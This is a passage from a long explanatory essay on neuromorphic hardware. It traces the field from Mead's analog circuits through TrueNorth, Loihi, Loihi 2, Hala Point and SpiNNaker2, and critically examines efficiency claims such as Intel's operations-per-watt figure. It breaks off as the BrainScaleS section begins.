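# Neuromorphic hardware as a route to brain-like AI

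## What neuromorphic hardware is and what its builders hoped for

Neuromorphic hardware consists of computer chips organised in some ways like nervous systems. Most contain many small units that send one another brief pulses, as nerve cells do, and keep memory beside the circuits that compute. Engineers have built them since the 1980s. The first were analog circuits that imitated the eye and the inner ear, and later designs also included digital processors with a million or more artificial neurons. Nearly all the builders wanted to save energy. Many also wanted machines that learn as they run, and a few hoped that copying the brain would lead to general intelligence.

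The field starts from a difference in how computers and brains store data. A conventional computer keeps its processor and memory apart, and it spends much of its time and energy moving data between them. Engineers call this design the von Neumann architecture, and John Backus named the link between processor and memory the von Neumann bottleneck. Dharmendra Modha (2008), in *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program*, quotes Backus's complaint that much of the traffic is not useful data, only information about where to find it. A brain has no such divide, because the connections between its cells both store what the animal has learned and take part in the processing. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.

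The size of the brain's efficiency advantage depends on what one counts as an operation. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), Carver Mead estimated that a microprocessor of the time performed about 10 million operations a second on one watt, so each operation used about a ten-millionth of a joule. For the brain, Mead counted every arrival of a pulse at a connection as one operation, and assumed ten arrivals a second at each connection and a total power of a few watts. On these figures, the brain was a billion times more efficient. Assuming 20 watts for the brain instead shrinks the ratio severalfold, and it is far from clear how many machine operations one pulse at one connection is worth.

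Mead's account of where the energy goes has held up better than the ratio. A digital operation used about a million times as much energy as switching a single transistor. A factor of 100 came from charging wires, which made up most of the load on each signal, and the other factor of 10,000 came from the number of transistors that had to switch for one operation. Designers could reduce the first loss in any technology by keeping data close to where they are used. Mead proposed reducing the second by using the physics of the transistor to do the arithmetic directly, which requires analog circuits. Three decades later, in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, Mead (2022) estimated the loss from moving data within a chip at more than a thousandfold, with at least another thousandfold for signals that leave the chip.

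### Neurons, synapses, spikes and weights

A neuron is a nerve cell. Signals from other neurons raise or lower the voltage across its membrane, and when the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, to other neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron's spike acts on the next neuron. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with experience. An artificial neural network represents that strength with a stored number called a weight. Synapses greatly outnumber neurons, by roughly 10,000 to one in mice and rats according to Modha, so the designer of a brain-like chip has to worry mostly about storing and accessing weights.

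The usual artificial version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron:

V[t+1] = a V[t] + input

Here V is the neuron's internal state, the counterpart of the membrane voltage, and t counts time steps. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of V that remains from one step to the next; the rest leaks away. The input is the sum of the weights of all synapses that have just received a spike. When V reaches the threshold, the neuron sends a spike and V returns to zero.

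With a = 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a steady input of 0.3, V rises from zero to 0.30, 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03, so the neuron spikes at step 4. It then resets and repeats, spiking every four steps. If the input is halved to 0.15, the first spike comes at step 11. At 0.1 the neuron never spikes, because the leak cancels the gain before V reaches 1.

Whether the neuron fires also depends on when spikes arrive. Suppose it has two synapses, with weights 0.8 and 0.3. A spike at the stronger synapse raises V to 0.8. If a spike reaches the weaker synapse at the next step, V becomes 0.72 + 0.30 = 1.02 and the neuron fires. If the second spike arrives one step later, V reaches only 0.95 and the neuron does not fire. A single neuron of this kind can therefore detect that two events happened close together.

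A network of such units is a spiking neural network (SNN). In a conventional neural network, the kind behind today's language models, each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the results and passes on a number at every step, whether or not anything has changed. A spiking neuron below its threshold sends nothing, so the circuits that carry its spikes can stay idle. Engineers call this event-driven operation.

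### From silicon retinas to national programmes

The first neuromorphic chips needed none of this. In the late 1980s, Misha Mahowald, working with Mead at the California Institute of Technology, built a silicon retina in which each pixel had a light sensor and resistive links to its six neighbours. Current spreading through the links settled at a weighted average of the light nearby, so the chip needed no program to compute it. Each pixel's output was the difference between its own reading and that average, so an evenly lit wall produced almost no signal and an edge produced a strong one. Mead describes the outputs as continuous voltages, not spikes.

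The retina also exposed the main problem with analog circuits. No two transistors are exactly alike, so the chip produced a random pattern even under uniform light. Mead addressed this with a second retina, in which ultraviolet light let charge move on or off an insulated part of each pixel until the outputs evened out. Mead called this the simplest form of learning, and expected the same feedback, repeated through many layers, to let a system build a model of its surroundings. Mead estimated that these chips used 10,000 times less energy per operation than comparable digital chips, but 100,000 times more than the brain.

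Large public programmes followed in the 2000s. The European Union's FACETS project began in September 2005 with 10.5 million euros for four years and 13 research groups led by physicists at Heidelberg University. *Fast Analog Computing with Emergent Transient States* (FACETS Consortium, 2005) describes the project's plan to measure real cells and circuits, model them on a supercomputer, and then build them in analog silicon that would run up to 100,000 times faster than biology. At that speed, a year of neural activity would take about five minutes.

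The United States followed in April 2008, when DARPA, the Department of Defense's research agency, invited proposals for a programme called SyNAPSE. In the call, much of which Modha (2008) reproduces in *SyNAPSE*, DARPA asked for electronic machines "scalable to biological levels" and treated brains as the standard to match. It funded a team at IBM, led by Modha, and another at HRL Laboratories, a Californian research company. HRL's project leader told Nanowerk (2008) that later phases would reach about 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses, in the range of a small rodent's brain. IBM's TrueNorth chip, delivered in 2014, had one million neurons and 256 million synapses, though engineers could tile several together.

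Europe's effort grew into the Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. The project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* puts its cost at 607 million euros, including partners' contributions. It supported two large machines, BrainScaleS in Heidelberg and SpiNNaker in Manchester. In its 2018 user guide, *The HBP Neuromorphic Computing Platform*, the project offered both to neuroscientists and engineers who wanted to simulate networks of spiking neurons. The machines were therefore meant as scientific instruments for studying brains, which is different from what an AI developer would want from a chip. This purpose explains why the Heidelberg group cared so much about running faster than biology, since researchers could then simulate slow biological processes in a convenient amount of laboratory time. SpiNNaker runs in real time, at the same speed as biology.

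### Three hopes

Writers on neuromorphic hardware often conflate three hopes for it. The first is that it will perform the same tasks using less energy. The second is that machines will keep learning during use, changing their weights after they leave the laboratory. The third is that copying how the brain is organised will lead to general intelligence.

Neuromorphic hardware could fulfill some of its builders' hopes without fulfilling the others. A chip may run a fixed network on very little power but never learn anything new, or it may learn continuously but waste energy. Even a machine that learns continuously on very little power may not be intelligent.

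The programmes' own documents differ considerably in which of the three they put forward. The clearest statement for FACETS is *Heidelberg Physicists coordinate new large scale European Project*, on CORDIS, the EU's research database. For IBM, the sources are Modha's post and the company's announcement, *IBM Seeks to Build the Computer of the Future* (2008). DARPA restated its aim in *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014). CORDIS also has the description of the Human Brain Project's preparatory study. The most recent document is Intel's April 2024 announcement of its Hala Point machine.

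| Document | Cheaper computation | Learning during use | General intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mead, 1990 | Yes, by orders of magnitude | Yes, growing out of adaptation | No |
| FACETS launch, CORDIS | Yes, "very low power consumption" | Yes, adaptation and self-organisation | No |
| DARPA's call of 2008, in Modha | Yes | Yes, automatic learning from the environment | Yes, "useful, intelligent machines" |
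| IBM in 2008, Modha and *IBM Seeks to Build the Computer of the Future* | Yes, rivalling the brain's low power | Yes | Yes, "mind-like" machines |
| DARPA, 2014 | Yes, the main point | No | No, only perception and control |
| Human Brain Project study, CORDIS | Yes | Implied; the brain as a self-learning computer | Loosely, "more intelligent" devices |
| Intel, 2024 | Yes | Yes, for future systems | No |

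The most telling change is in how DARPA described its aim. In its 2008 call, DARPA sought an entirely new kind of machine. It argued that programmable computers depend on algorithms that people write, and that the real world demands an intelligence no algorithm had yet captured. In 2011 the agency still spoke of a "new generation of intelligent electronic machines", according to *DARPA Developing Brain-Modeled Machines* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2011). By the time a chip existed, the aim had become perception and control at a fraction of the usual power, for drones, robots and remote sensors. A later DARPA programme summary mentions low-power computers but not intelligence.

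Modha made the plainest argument for the third hope. He argued that because the mind arises from the brain, reverse engineering what the brain computes is perhaps the cheapest and quickest way to build a machine as versatile as the mind. He thought spikes would be a key part of it.

There are two gaps in this argument. First, the neuron equation above runs on any laptop. If some arrangement of such neurons would be intelligent, an ordinary computer could run it too, more slowly or at greater expense. A special chip makes the experiment faster or cheaper, which may matter enormously in practice, but it does not supply the intelligence. The FACETS Consortium did plan to investigate whether neural circuits have computational properties outside the standard Turing model of computing, which would have been a reason for the hardware itself to matter. Second, nobody can copy an organisation they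 do not know. The consortium's slides listed conventional computing as "well understood" and neural computation as "not understood", and Modha conceded that the human mind has no definition or specification.

Events also went against DARPA's premise. Mead recalls that in 1989 some researchers were building special low-power circuits for the senses, while others were running neural networks as programs on general-purpose computers. These networks learned by backpropagation, a method that adjusts weights by working backwards from the network's errors. In 2012 a network of this kind, trained on two graphics processing units (GPUs, chips that do dense arithmetic in parallel), won the ImageNet image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. DARPA had been right that machines would do better by learning from data than by following hand-written rules for every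 object, but they turned out not to need new hardware to do so.

The hope that neuromorphic hardware will learn during use remains more open, and it is easily confused with the hope of saving energy. Intel suggests that future language models on neuromorphic chips could save gigawatt-hours because they would learn continuously and would not need periodic retraining. That saving would come from the learning method rather than from doing arithmetic using less energy, and Intel presents continuous learning as a prospect for research. Similarly, after ten years of Europe's Human Brain Project, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) credits the project with significant advances and describes energy-efficient machines with brain-like learning as something it could lead to.

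### Two meanings of "neuromorphic"

"Neuromorphic" usually means chips that compute with spikes, such as TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and the two European machines. In a broader sense, it also includes chips that only place memory beside computation. The best-known example is IBM's NorthPole, which Modha's group presented in 2023. It spreads its memory among its computing cores, as a brain spreads its synapses among its neurons, but it runs conventional networks and passes ordinary numbers instead of spikes.

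The older definitions allow both. Mead used "neuromorphic" for whole systems built on the organising principles of the nervous system, and the University of Washington's *Neuromorphic engineering* includes systems based on either the physical properties of nervous systems or their ways of representing information. It also warns against calling circuits neuromorphic merely because they are analog.

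The broad sense of "neuromorphic" has no clear boundary. Google's tensor processing unit, a chip for conventional networks, arranges its multiplying circuits so that data pass only between neighbours, and Mead admires it as an example of mixing memory with processing. Its designers reported 30 to 80 times more operations per unit of energy than the processors and GPUs of its generation. Event-driven messages no longer distinguish spiking chips either, since Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors for conventional AI, also uses them. An energy figure for a "neuromorphic" chip therefore means little unless one knows which kind of chip it is. For example, a good result from NorthPole is evidence for keeping weights close to the arithmetic, but not for using spikes.

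## How TrueNorth and Loihi compute with spikes

TrueNorth and Loihi are digital chips. A spike inside them is a short packet of data, most importantly an address, rather than a voltage pulse shaped like a nerve cell's. IBM presented TrueNorth in 2014, and Intel followed with Loihi in 2018 and Loihi 2 in 2021. All three chips consist of many small cores joined by a network. Each core keeps its neurons' weights in its own memory, so it doesn't have to fetch anything from a separate memory chip when a spike arrives.

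### One spike through a core

TrueNorth has a simpler core than Loihi. *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing* (Esser, Merolla and colleagues, 2016) describes TrueNorth as a chip with 4,096 cores, each with 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a switch wherever a line crosses a neuron. A packet carries the address of one core and one of its input lines, and routers pass it across the chip to that destination.

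The core then looks up which neurons have their switch on for that line. Every input line has a type, numbered 1 to 4, and every neuron has a table of four weights, one for each type. The core adds the weight for the line's type to the neuron's state V. Suppose a spike arrives on line 17, which is type 2. Neuron 40 has its switch on and its table is 5, −3, 1, 0, so its V falls by 3. Neuron 41 also has its switch on, and the second weight in its table is 8, so its V rises by 8. Neuron 42 has its switch off, so the spike doesn't affect it.

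The core does this for all the spikes due in the current time step, which IBM calls a tick. It also updates every neuron:

V[t+1] = V[t] + input + L

The input is the sum of the weights just looked up, and L is the leak, a fixed whole number between −255 and 255. The leaky neuron described earlier lost a fraction of V at each step, but this one gains or loses a constant amount, which requires only addition, not multiplication. The threshold and reset normally work as before.

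According to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019), a TrueNorth core uses one circuit to process all 256 of its neurons in turn, and 12.75 KB of memory to hold their states, switches and settings. The memory also holds the address to which each neuron sends its spikes and a delay of 1 to 15 ticks. When a neuron fires, the core puts the address on a new packet and sends the packet to the router.

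Loihi's cores go through the same stages. A diagram by Davies (2018), who leads Intel's neuromorphic research, shows a memory for synapses, a unit that adds up the incoming weights, a unit that updates the neurons, and a list of destinations. If a neuron has several destination cores, its core sends a message to each. On Loihi 2, the messages travel along a row of routers and then along a column (Timcheck, Pierro and Shrestha, 2026, *A Compute and Communication Runtime Model for Loihi 2*).

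### Time steps without a global clock

An ordinary processor has a clock signal that triggers every circuit's next step billions of times a second, even when the circuit has nothing to do. TrueNorth and Loihi do most of their work without one, but a neuron's state depends on which spikes arrive together, so the cores still need shared time steps to determine which spikes count as simultaneous.

An external tick, normally sent 1,000 times a second, starts each TrueNorth core working through its waiting spikes. The circuits then run at their own pace and fall idle, so the tick is not a clock in the traditional sense, as Carney (2017) points out. A spike always takes effect at least one tick after the neuron fired, so its travel time on the network makes no difference as long as it arrives in time. This makes the chip predictable, and IBM's software simulator matches it exactly.

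Loihi has no fixed tick. Davies (2019) lays out its cycle as follows:

1. Every core updates its neurons and compares them with their thresholds.
2. Neurons above the threshold send spike messages to their destination cores.
3. When the network has delivered the spikes, the cores exchange "barrier" messages to confirm that they have finished.
4. All cores move on to the next step.

An Intel patent application by Davies, Lines and Tse (2018), *Neuromorphic Core And Chip Traffic Control*, covers such messages between cores and between chips. A step on Loihi therefore lasts as long as its slowest part, and a quiet network gets through its steps quickly. Intel's 2021 technical brief, *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, puts the shortest possible step on Loihi 2 at under 200 nanoseconds. At that speed a network runs up to 5,000 times faster than biological neurons.

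Timcheck and colleagues, who work at Intel, turned this cycle into a formula for the length of one step:

T = max(neuron updates, synaptic operations, memory reads, busiest link, synchronisation)

Each of the first three terms is the time that one kind of work takes on the core with the most of it to do, and the fourth is the time that the most crowded network link needs to carry its messages. These activities overlap, so the formula uses only the longest time. The result is a lower bound, but its correlation with the measured times was at least 0.97 on every workload that Timcheck and colleagues tried.

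The fourth term has a surprisingly large effect for a design meant to avoid moving data. When the researchers placed the same network on different cores of the chip, its speed changed greatly because the messages crowded onto different links. They also calculated the traffic when 64 cores each send to 64 receiving cores. The busiest link carries twice as much traffic if the cores fill a compact square as it does if they form an X, but the X needs a grid of routers 16 times as large. This calculation is for larger networks than a single Loihi 2 chip, which has only 32 routers. Keeping weights beside the arithmetic removes the traffic between processor and memory, but the spikes still have to cross the chip.

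These chips are only partly event-driven. They send messages and perform synaptic operations only when neurons spike, but they must update the neurons at every time step, even when the network is silent, because a neuron with a leak changes even without input.

### What TrueNorth gave up to save power

TrueNorth's way of storing weights saves memory. The on/off switches for a core's 65,536 synapses use one bit each, or 8 KB in total, which is nearly two-thirds of the core's memory. If each synapse instead had its own weight with the same range as those in the tables, the weights alone would take 72 KB. The drawback is that all lines of the same type that connect to a given neuron must affect it equally.

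The wiring also limits each neuron to sending its spikes to one input line on one core. From there the spikes can reach any of that core's 256 neurons, but reaching a second core requires a duplicate neuron. Programmers therefore use many of the chip's one million neurons as duplicates.

TrueNorth also cannot learn, because it has no circuits for changing its weights as it runs. A network has to be trained elsewhere and then loaded onto the chip. Esser and colleagues, most of them from the team that built the chip, trained theirs on ordinary GPUs and allowed only weights of −1, 0 and +1. To get these values, they gave each unit two input lines on the receiving core, one with a weight of +1 and one with −1, and switched on whichever they needed. This halved the number of different inputs a core could take, from 256 to 128.

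They set the neurons' threshold to 1 and did not let V fall below 0. V was therefore zero at the end of every tick, whether or not it had reached the threshold, and the neuron carried nothing over to the next tick. It behaved exactly like a unit in a conventional network whose output can only be 0 or 1. The researchers wanted this because it let them train the network with standard methods and classify one image per tick. So the networks that made TrueNorth competitive at recognising images did not use the accumulation over time that distinguishes a spiking neuron.

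The chip still uses impressively little power, about 70 milliwatts in real-time operation. The 2016 networks ran at 1,200 to 2,600 frames per second on 25 to 275 milliwatts. Modha (2014), in *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, gives an efficiency of 46 billion synaptic operations per second per watt, or about 22 trillionths of a joule per operation. If that figure and the 70 milliwatts describe the same kind of run, the chip was doing about 3.2 billion synaptic operations per second, or roughly a dozen for each of its 256 million synapses. This is close to the ten per second that Mead assumed for the brain, and extremely slow for silicon. TrueNorth needs so little power largely because it does so little per second. Each operation also only adds a small whole number to V, so it isn't directly comparable to the multiplications that GPU makers count.

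### Loihi and on-chip learning

Loihi has fewer and larger cores than TrueNorth, 128 of them with about 1,000 neurons each. Its main addition is a learning engine in every core, which works with traces. A trace is a number that jumps whenever a neuron spikes and then decays exponentially, so it reflects how recently and how often the neuron has been active. A programmer writes a rule that combines the traces of the sending and receiving neurons, and the core uses the result to raise or lower the weight of the synapse between them. The rule can also include a reward signal that the chip broadcasts to many synapses at once.

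This kind of learning suits the hardware because all the information it uses is available in or near the core that holds the weight. It is also limited, because standard training calculates a separate error for each unit, and a single signal sent to all units cannot carry these separate errors. Intel changed this in Loihi 2 by letting each neuron supply its own signal to the learning rules for its synapses.

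### Loihi 2's programmable neurons and graded spikes

In *An Interview with Intel Lab's Mike Davies* (Cutress, 2021), Davies said the results from Loihi suggested that more complex neurons led to more useful applications. Intel's researchers had not expected this, and some people in the field had thought the neuron's details unimportant compared with the collective behavior of many neurons. One example of a more complex neuron is one that oscillates after a spike instead of simply decaying. Networks of such neurons could solve the same problems with fewer neurons and weights, but Loihi's fixed circuits did not support them.

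In Loihi 2, a neuron is a short program. It can read and write the neuron's stored variables, add, multiply, compare two numbers, jump to another instruction and send a spike. Davies admitted to Cutress that biology has no programmable neurons. He argued that the brain has thousands of neuron types, and that one programmable type is a more practical way to cover them than thousands of different circuits.

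The other large change in Loihi 2 was to the spike. On the first Loihi, as on TrueNorth, a spike either happens or does not. Units with on/off spikes usually send values by rate coding, in which the number of spikes over some period represents the value, so sending the number 40 takes about 40 spikes and enough time steps to send them. A graded spike on Loihi 2 carries a whole number, so one message is enough. The number can have up to 32 bits, though Intel says that programmers typically use eight, which takes negligible extra energy.

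This brings the chip closer to a conventional AI accelerator, as one can see from the arithmetic. When an on/off spike arrives, the core adds the weight w to the neuron's input. When a graded spike with value s arrives, the core adds s × w. Over all the incoming spikes, the neuron receives

s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃ + …

which is the same weighted sum that a unit in a conventional network computes. One synaptic operation has become one multiply-accumulate, the basic step of matrix arithmetic, and Timcheck and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms. Their main test program simply multiplies a vector by a matrix.

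Loihi 2 keeps all its weights on the chip and does no arithmetic for units that send nothing. Intel uses this in what it calls sigma-delta networks, whose units calculate ordinary numbers but send a message only when their value has changed enough since their last message. If a unit's value goes from 40 to 41 and then to 55, with a threshold of 5, it sends 40, then nothing, then 15, and the receiving neuron adds up the changes. In Intel's simulations of one nine-layer network, this was over ten times faster and more energy-efficient on Loihi 2 than rate coding, an earlier method, was on Loihi. The simulations did not compare either chip with a GPU.

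In the following comparison, the details of the two Loihi chips come from Intel's brief, and those of TrueNorth come from Esser and colleagues and *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications*.

| | TrueNorth (2014) | Loihi (2018) | Loihi 2 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | 28 nm | Intel 14 nm | Intel 4 |
| Cores | 4,096 | 128 | 128 |
| Neurons, at most | 1 million | 128,000 | 1 million |
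| Synapses, at most | 256 million | 128 million | 120 million |
| Neuron model | Integrate-and-fire, adjustable | Leaky integrate-and-fire, adjustable | Any short program |
| Content of a spike | None beyond its arrival | None beyond its arrival | Whole number of up to 32 bits |
| On-chip learning | None | Programmable rules, shared reward signal | Programmable rules, separate signal for each neuron |

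Loihi 2 has eight times as many neurons as Loihi but slightly fewer synapses, so the neuron count alone is a misleading measure of its size. The synapse count can also mislead. Each Loihi 2 core has at most 128 KB of memory for synapses, so a chip with 120 million synapses has only about one bit for each. With 8-bit weights, a chip has room for about 17 million. Networks with a regular structure can fit more synapses, because the chip can store a repeated pattern of weights once and reuse it.

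### Pohoiki Springs and Hala Point

No Loihi chip uses external memory for its weights, so running a larger network requires more chips. In March 2020, Intel announced Pohoiki Springs, which fit 768 Loihi chips with a total of 100 million neurons into a case the size of five standard servers and ran on less than 500 watts. It worked, but the links between chips were far slower than those within them, and messages piled up at the slower links. Davies told Cutress that this had held back many of the workloads. Loihi 2 raised the effective capacity of the links more than 60 times, partly through faster circuits and partly by compressing the traffic.

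Davies also acknowledged the cost. He wanted the smallest transistors available so that a "modest size workload" would not need 768 chips. A Loihi system has to hold every weight in expensive memory on the processor chips, even those it rarely uses, whereas a GPU can keep a large network in cheap external memory and fetch the weights as needed.

Intel announced Hala Point on April 17, 2024, and first installed it at Sandia National Laboratories. It has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven, with up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel compares the number of neurons to that in an owl's brain. But Hala Point has only about 110 synapses per neuron, compared with the roughly 10,000 that Modha cites for mice and rats. By the same calculation as for the single chip, the whole machine has room for about 18 billion separate 8-bit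 weights.

### Intel's figure of 15 trillion operations per watt

Intel says that Hala Point reaches up to 20 quadrillion operations per second (20 petaops) and exceeds 15 trillion operations per second per watt on conventional neural networks. But 20 petaops divided by 2,600 watts is only 7.7 trillion operations per second per watt.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that 2,600 watts is a maximum and the test used less. At 15 trillion operations per watt, 20 petaops would take about 1,330 watts, about half the maximum. Intel does not give the power it measured, so this is a guess, but ratings and tests commonly differ in this way.

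What Intel counted as an operation matters far more. In the same announcement, Intel says Hala Point can process 380 trillion 8-bit synapses a second. If each counts as one multiplication and one addition, that is 0.76 petaops, or about 1/26 of the 20 petaops figure.

A footnote on the test network probably explains the difference. The network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons, but Intel had removed 90% of the connections, and only 10% of the neurons sent a message at any step. A machine that skips both the missing connections and the silent neurons does only 1% of the full network's multiplications. If Intel counted both kinds of skipped multiplication as work done, Hala Point would have to process 100 trillion synapses a second to reach 20 petaops, well within its limit of 380 trillion. Counting only one kind would require 1,000 trillion, which exceeds that limit. The full network, with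 62 billion weights, would not have fitted into Hala Point.

So the 20 petaops almost certainly include operations that Hala Point skipped. If so, it carried out about 150 billion operations per second per watt, or 75 billion multiply-accumulates. That is less than double TrueNorth's 46 billion synaptic operations, even though Hala Point's Loihi 2 chips were made ten years later with far smaller transistors. However, Loihi 2 was multiplying 8-bit numbers, while TrueNorth was only adding.

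Counting avoided multiplications can be fair if a network with a tenth of the connections and a tenth of the activity performs its task just as well. But Intel fed its test network random noise, so the network had no task, and nobody can tell whether losing nine-tenths of its connections would have made it perform worse. The figure shows how fast Hala Point can run a network that is already that sparse, without showing that useful networks are that sparse.

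### Where Intel's programme stands

Loihi has always been a research chip. In 2021 Davies told Cutress that the programme had no defined roadmap and was about as basic as research at Intel gets. Since then Intel has built larger systems but no successor to Loihi 2. Several web pages announced the release of a "Loihi 3" in January 2026, but they appear unreliable. That month, Timcheck and colleagues published their model of Loihi 2 and remarked that mainstream adoption of neuromorphic hardware was slow. In July 2026 the programme's own web page, *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*, still presented Loihi 2 and the systems built from it, and did not mention a Loihi 3.

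Intel's management has nevertheless shown more interest lately. In May 2026 it made Pushkar Ranade chief technology officer, and his brief includes neuromorphic computing, quantum computing, photonics and new materials. In CIO's *Intel, behind in AI chips, bets on quantum and neuromorphic processors* (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel says this work will not help Intel's products in the next two years. Cutress, by then an analyst too, considers Intel's neuromorphic development the best in the industry, but expects technologies of this sort to work alongside today's processors rather than replace them.

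Peddie (2026) reported on December 3, in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years building a new architecture modelled on the brain, "possibly neuromorphic". His benchmark for power use is the human brain, which runs on 20 watts. Hala Point can draw 130 times as much and has about as many neurons as an owl.

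## How SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS imitate neurons

The Human Brain Project supported two machines for simulating brain tissue, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. SpiNNaker, from Manchester, consists of ordinary small processors running programs that calculate each neuron's voltage. BrainScaleS, from Heidelberg, instead has an electrical circuit for each neuron, with a real voltage that rises, leaks away and crosses a threshold.

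### SpiNNaker's small processors

A SpiNNaker chip has 18 ARM968 cores, a simple type of processor once common in mobile phones. According to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), each core has its own 96 KB of fast memory, and all 18 share another 128 MB. The cores are general-purpose, so researchers can simulate a different kind of neuron or learning rule by writing a new program.

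In 2018 the SpiNNaker machine in Manchester reached its full size of 57,600 chips, or 1,036,800 cores. The survey *Neuromorphic Processing and Sensing* (2020) states that a chip is acceptable if 17 of its 18 cores work, so the number of working cores may be slightly lower.

*The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) puts the capacity of one chip at 16,000 neurons. Each synapse takes 32 bits, and the chip's shared memory has room for about 32 million synapses, or 2,000 per neuron, compared with about 110 per neuron in Hala Point. But a SpiNNaker core has to fetch weights from the shared memory when a spike arrives, and IBM and Intel designed their chips to avoid this kind of traffic.

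### How one spike reaches many neurons

SpiNNaker's network is more brain-like than its processors. A nerve cell sends the same spike to thousands of others along a branching fibre. SpiNNaker does this with multicast packets, which its routers copy wherever the path divides. A packet normally has 40 bits, 32 of which identify the neuron that fired, and it doesn't include a synaptic weight or a destination.

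Each SpiNNaker chip has a router with a table, and each entry lists which of the six neighbouring chips and which local cores should receive a copy of a packet. Suppose a neuron on chip A has synapses with neurons on chip B, to the east, and on chip C, just beyond B. When the neuron fires, its core sends one packet carrying the neuron's number. A's router passes the packet to B, whose router delivers copies to two of B's cores and passes another to C. Each receiving core looks up the sender's number in its list of synapses and adds each synapse's weight to the input of the neuron it connects to.

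An entry can ignore some of the 32 bits, which keeps the tables short. If the numbers of the 256 neurons on one core differ only in their last eight bits, one entry covers them all. On Loihi, by contrast, a core sends a separate message to every destination core, and a TrueNorth neuron can reach only one core.

*Neuromorphic Processing and Sensing* gives the whole network's capacity as more than 5 billion packets a second. With every chip full, the machine would have about 920 million neurons, so each could send about five spikes a second.

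SpiNNaker's routers drop a packet that has waited too long for a busy link. Each router can hold only a few packets, and without this rule, packets waiting in a loop of routers could block one another forever. Losing an occasional spike rarely matters in a simulated brain, since real synapses often fail to pass on a spike too.

Some experiments need every packet, and *SpiNNTools* (2018) describes software that can recover dropped ones. The router puts a dropped packet in a register, and a core copies it from there and sends it again once the router is free. The hardware has only one such register, so if the router drops a second packet before the core has collected the first, the second is permanently lost. The software counts these losses and reports them at the end, so the researcher knows that the results may be wrong.

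### Keeping up with real time

SpiNNaker usually simulates one millisecond of neural activity per millisecond of real time. A timer wakes each core, which processes the spikes that have arrived, updates its neurons, sends out new spikes and goes back to sleep. The core has to finish before the timer goes off again.

The number of synaptic events a SpiNNaker core can process each second limits how often the neurons in a network can spike. Scholze and colleagues cite a maximum of about 6.1 million events a second for a core of the first SpiNNaker with 256 neurons, or about 24,000 per neuron. If each neuron has 2,000 synapses, the neurons that send to it can average no more than 12 spikes a second.

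On the newer SpiNNaker2, a core that runs late finishes its current step and starts the next one behind schedule. Some spikes from the new step may arrive before then, and the core treats them as part of the old one. It can catch up later, and the software logs the delay, but two runs of the same network may differ slightly. TrueNorth, by contrast, matches its simulator exactly.

### What SpiNNaker2 adds

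SpiNNaker2 was developed in the Human Brain Project under Christian Mayr of TU Dresden (TU Dresden, 2025). The chip has the same area as its predecessor but has 152 cores and can simulate about 150,000 neurons. Its designers kept SpiNNaker's programmable processors. Their design plan, *SpiNNaker 2* (2019), describes the flexibility of such processors as a major advantage over both TrueNorth and analog circuits.

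They also added special circuits for common calculations, including exponentials, random numbers and matrix arithmetic. Each core has 64 multiply-accumulate units for 8-bit numbers. If each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, 152 cores running at 300 million cycles a second could perform 5.8 trillion operations a second. Scholze and colleagues measured up to 4.6 trillion. The chip can therefore run conventional neural networks as well as spiking ones, or a mix of the two.

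SpiNNaker2 multiplies matrices efficiently only while the weights fit on the chip. In that case it reached 2.8 trillion operations per second per watt, about the same as the rating of Nvidia's small Jetson Orin Nano. The researchers also tested whole network layers, including the time and energy for fetching data from external memory. For a large matrix multiplication, SpiNNaker2 took 24.5 milliseconds and used 17 millijoules, while an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, took 0.034 milliseconds and used 4 millijoules. On a small layer, SpiNNaker2 used less energy than the GPU, 0.06 millijoules against 1.3, but the GPU's software could not process fewer than 17 inputs at a time, so the GPU did extra work.

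The other main addition is power management. Each core can run at 150 MHz on 0.5 volts or at 300 MHz on 0.8 volts, and can switch between the two at every time step. Scholze and colleagues tested this on a network of 7,859 spiking neurons that recognises hand gestures. At the high setting, the network ran in real time and used 1.02 joules for one second of input. At the low setting, the chip drew less power but took three seconds, so it used 2.01 joules. When cores switched to the high setting only after receiving many spikes, the network still ran in real time and used 0.74 joules, 28% less than at the constant high setting.

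Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems at Manchester, told Scallan (2026), in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, that the processors in these systems sleep when no spikes arrive. On SpiNNaker2, a sleeping core at the lower voltage uses 1.4 milliwatts and a busy one uses 2.7, so an idle network still uses about half the power of a busy one. Switching a core off completely reduces its power use to 0.4 milliwatts.

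Learning rules are also just programs on SpiNNaker2, so researchers can use rules that Loihi's learning engine does not support. But training with them can be very slow. Scholze and colleagues trained a spiking network to recognise spoken keywords with e-prop, a rule that uses mostly local information. This took 500 hours on SpiNNaker2 and two on an Nvidia V100 GPU. They report that SpiNNaker2 needed an eighth of the energy, but they counted only the share of each chip's standby power that matched the part in use, which was 8% of SpiNNaker2 and 27% of the GPU. With all the power counted, SpiNNaker2 used about 525 kilojoules and the GPU about 646, a saving of less than a fifth. The researchers expect to speed up the training considerably by keeping the data in memory beside the chip and processing several examples in parallel.

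### BrainScaleS and its fast circuits

In BrainScaleS, the counterpart of a cell's membrane is a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. In the simplest version of the circuit, its voltage V follows

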